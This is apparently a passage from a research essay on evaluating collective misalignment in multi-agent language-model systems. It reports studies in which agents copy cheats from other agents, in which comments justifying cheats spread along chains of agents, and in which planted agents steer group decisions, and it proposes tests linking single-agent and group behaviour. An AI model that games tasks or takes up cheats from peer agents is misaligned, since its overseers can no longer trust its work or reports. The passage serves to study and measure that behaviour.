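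These results show that a group's cheating rate is not a property of the model. An agent's susceptibility to the others may still be one, because De Marzo and colleagues used agents' response curves to predict which groups could get stuck on the opinion their agents were biased against. How an agent responds to others is probably a property of the model, while the group's cheating rate also depends on what each agent sees, how hard the task is and how the group started.

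To test this view, an evaluator could measure how single agents respond to prepared records, use the results to predict the cheating rate in a live group of a new size and shape, and then run that group. Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, came close to this test. They accurately forecast how groups would respond to planted agents that always argued for one decision, but they fitted their response curve to ordinary group behaviour rather than to the responses of isolated agents. The new size matters because *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that outcomes change with group size in a non-linear way that differs between models.

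If the forecast failed, the evaluator could show the live group's records to new single agents. If these agents cheated as often as the live agents had, the original probes had missed inputs that the group produces. If they cheated less, something outside the records must have mattered, such as private messages or an agent's own history.

Tests of a single agent seem likely to miss inputs that it would meet in practice. When Hu and colleagues passed code along chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents working on hard tasks, comments justifying one kind of cheat became more common and more persuasive. GPT-5.5 copied another kind of cheat in less than 1% of first attempts, but in 15% to 25% of cases where its first attempt had failed and it had received feedback. Who wrote the cheat can also matter. In one of Vaid's comparisons, 48 of 84 agents copied cheats written by other agents and only 11 of 84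 copied cheats written by the experimenters, so testing with only the experimenters' cheats would have made the model look fairly resistant.
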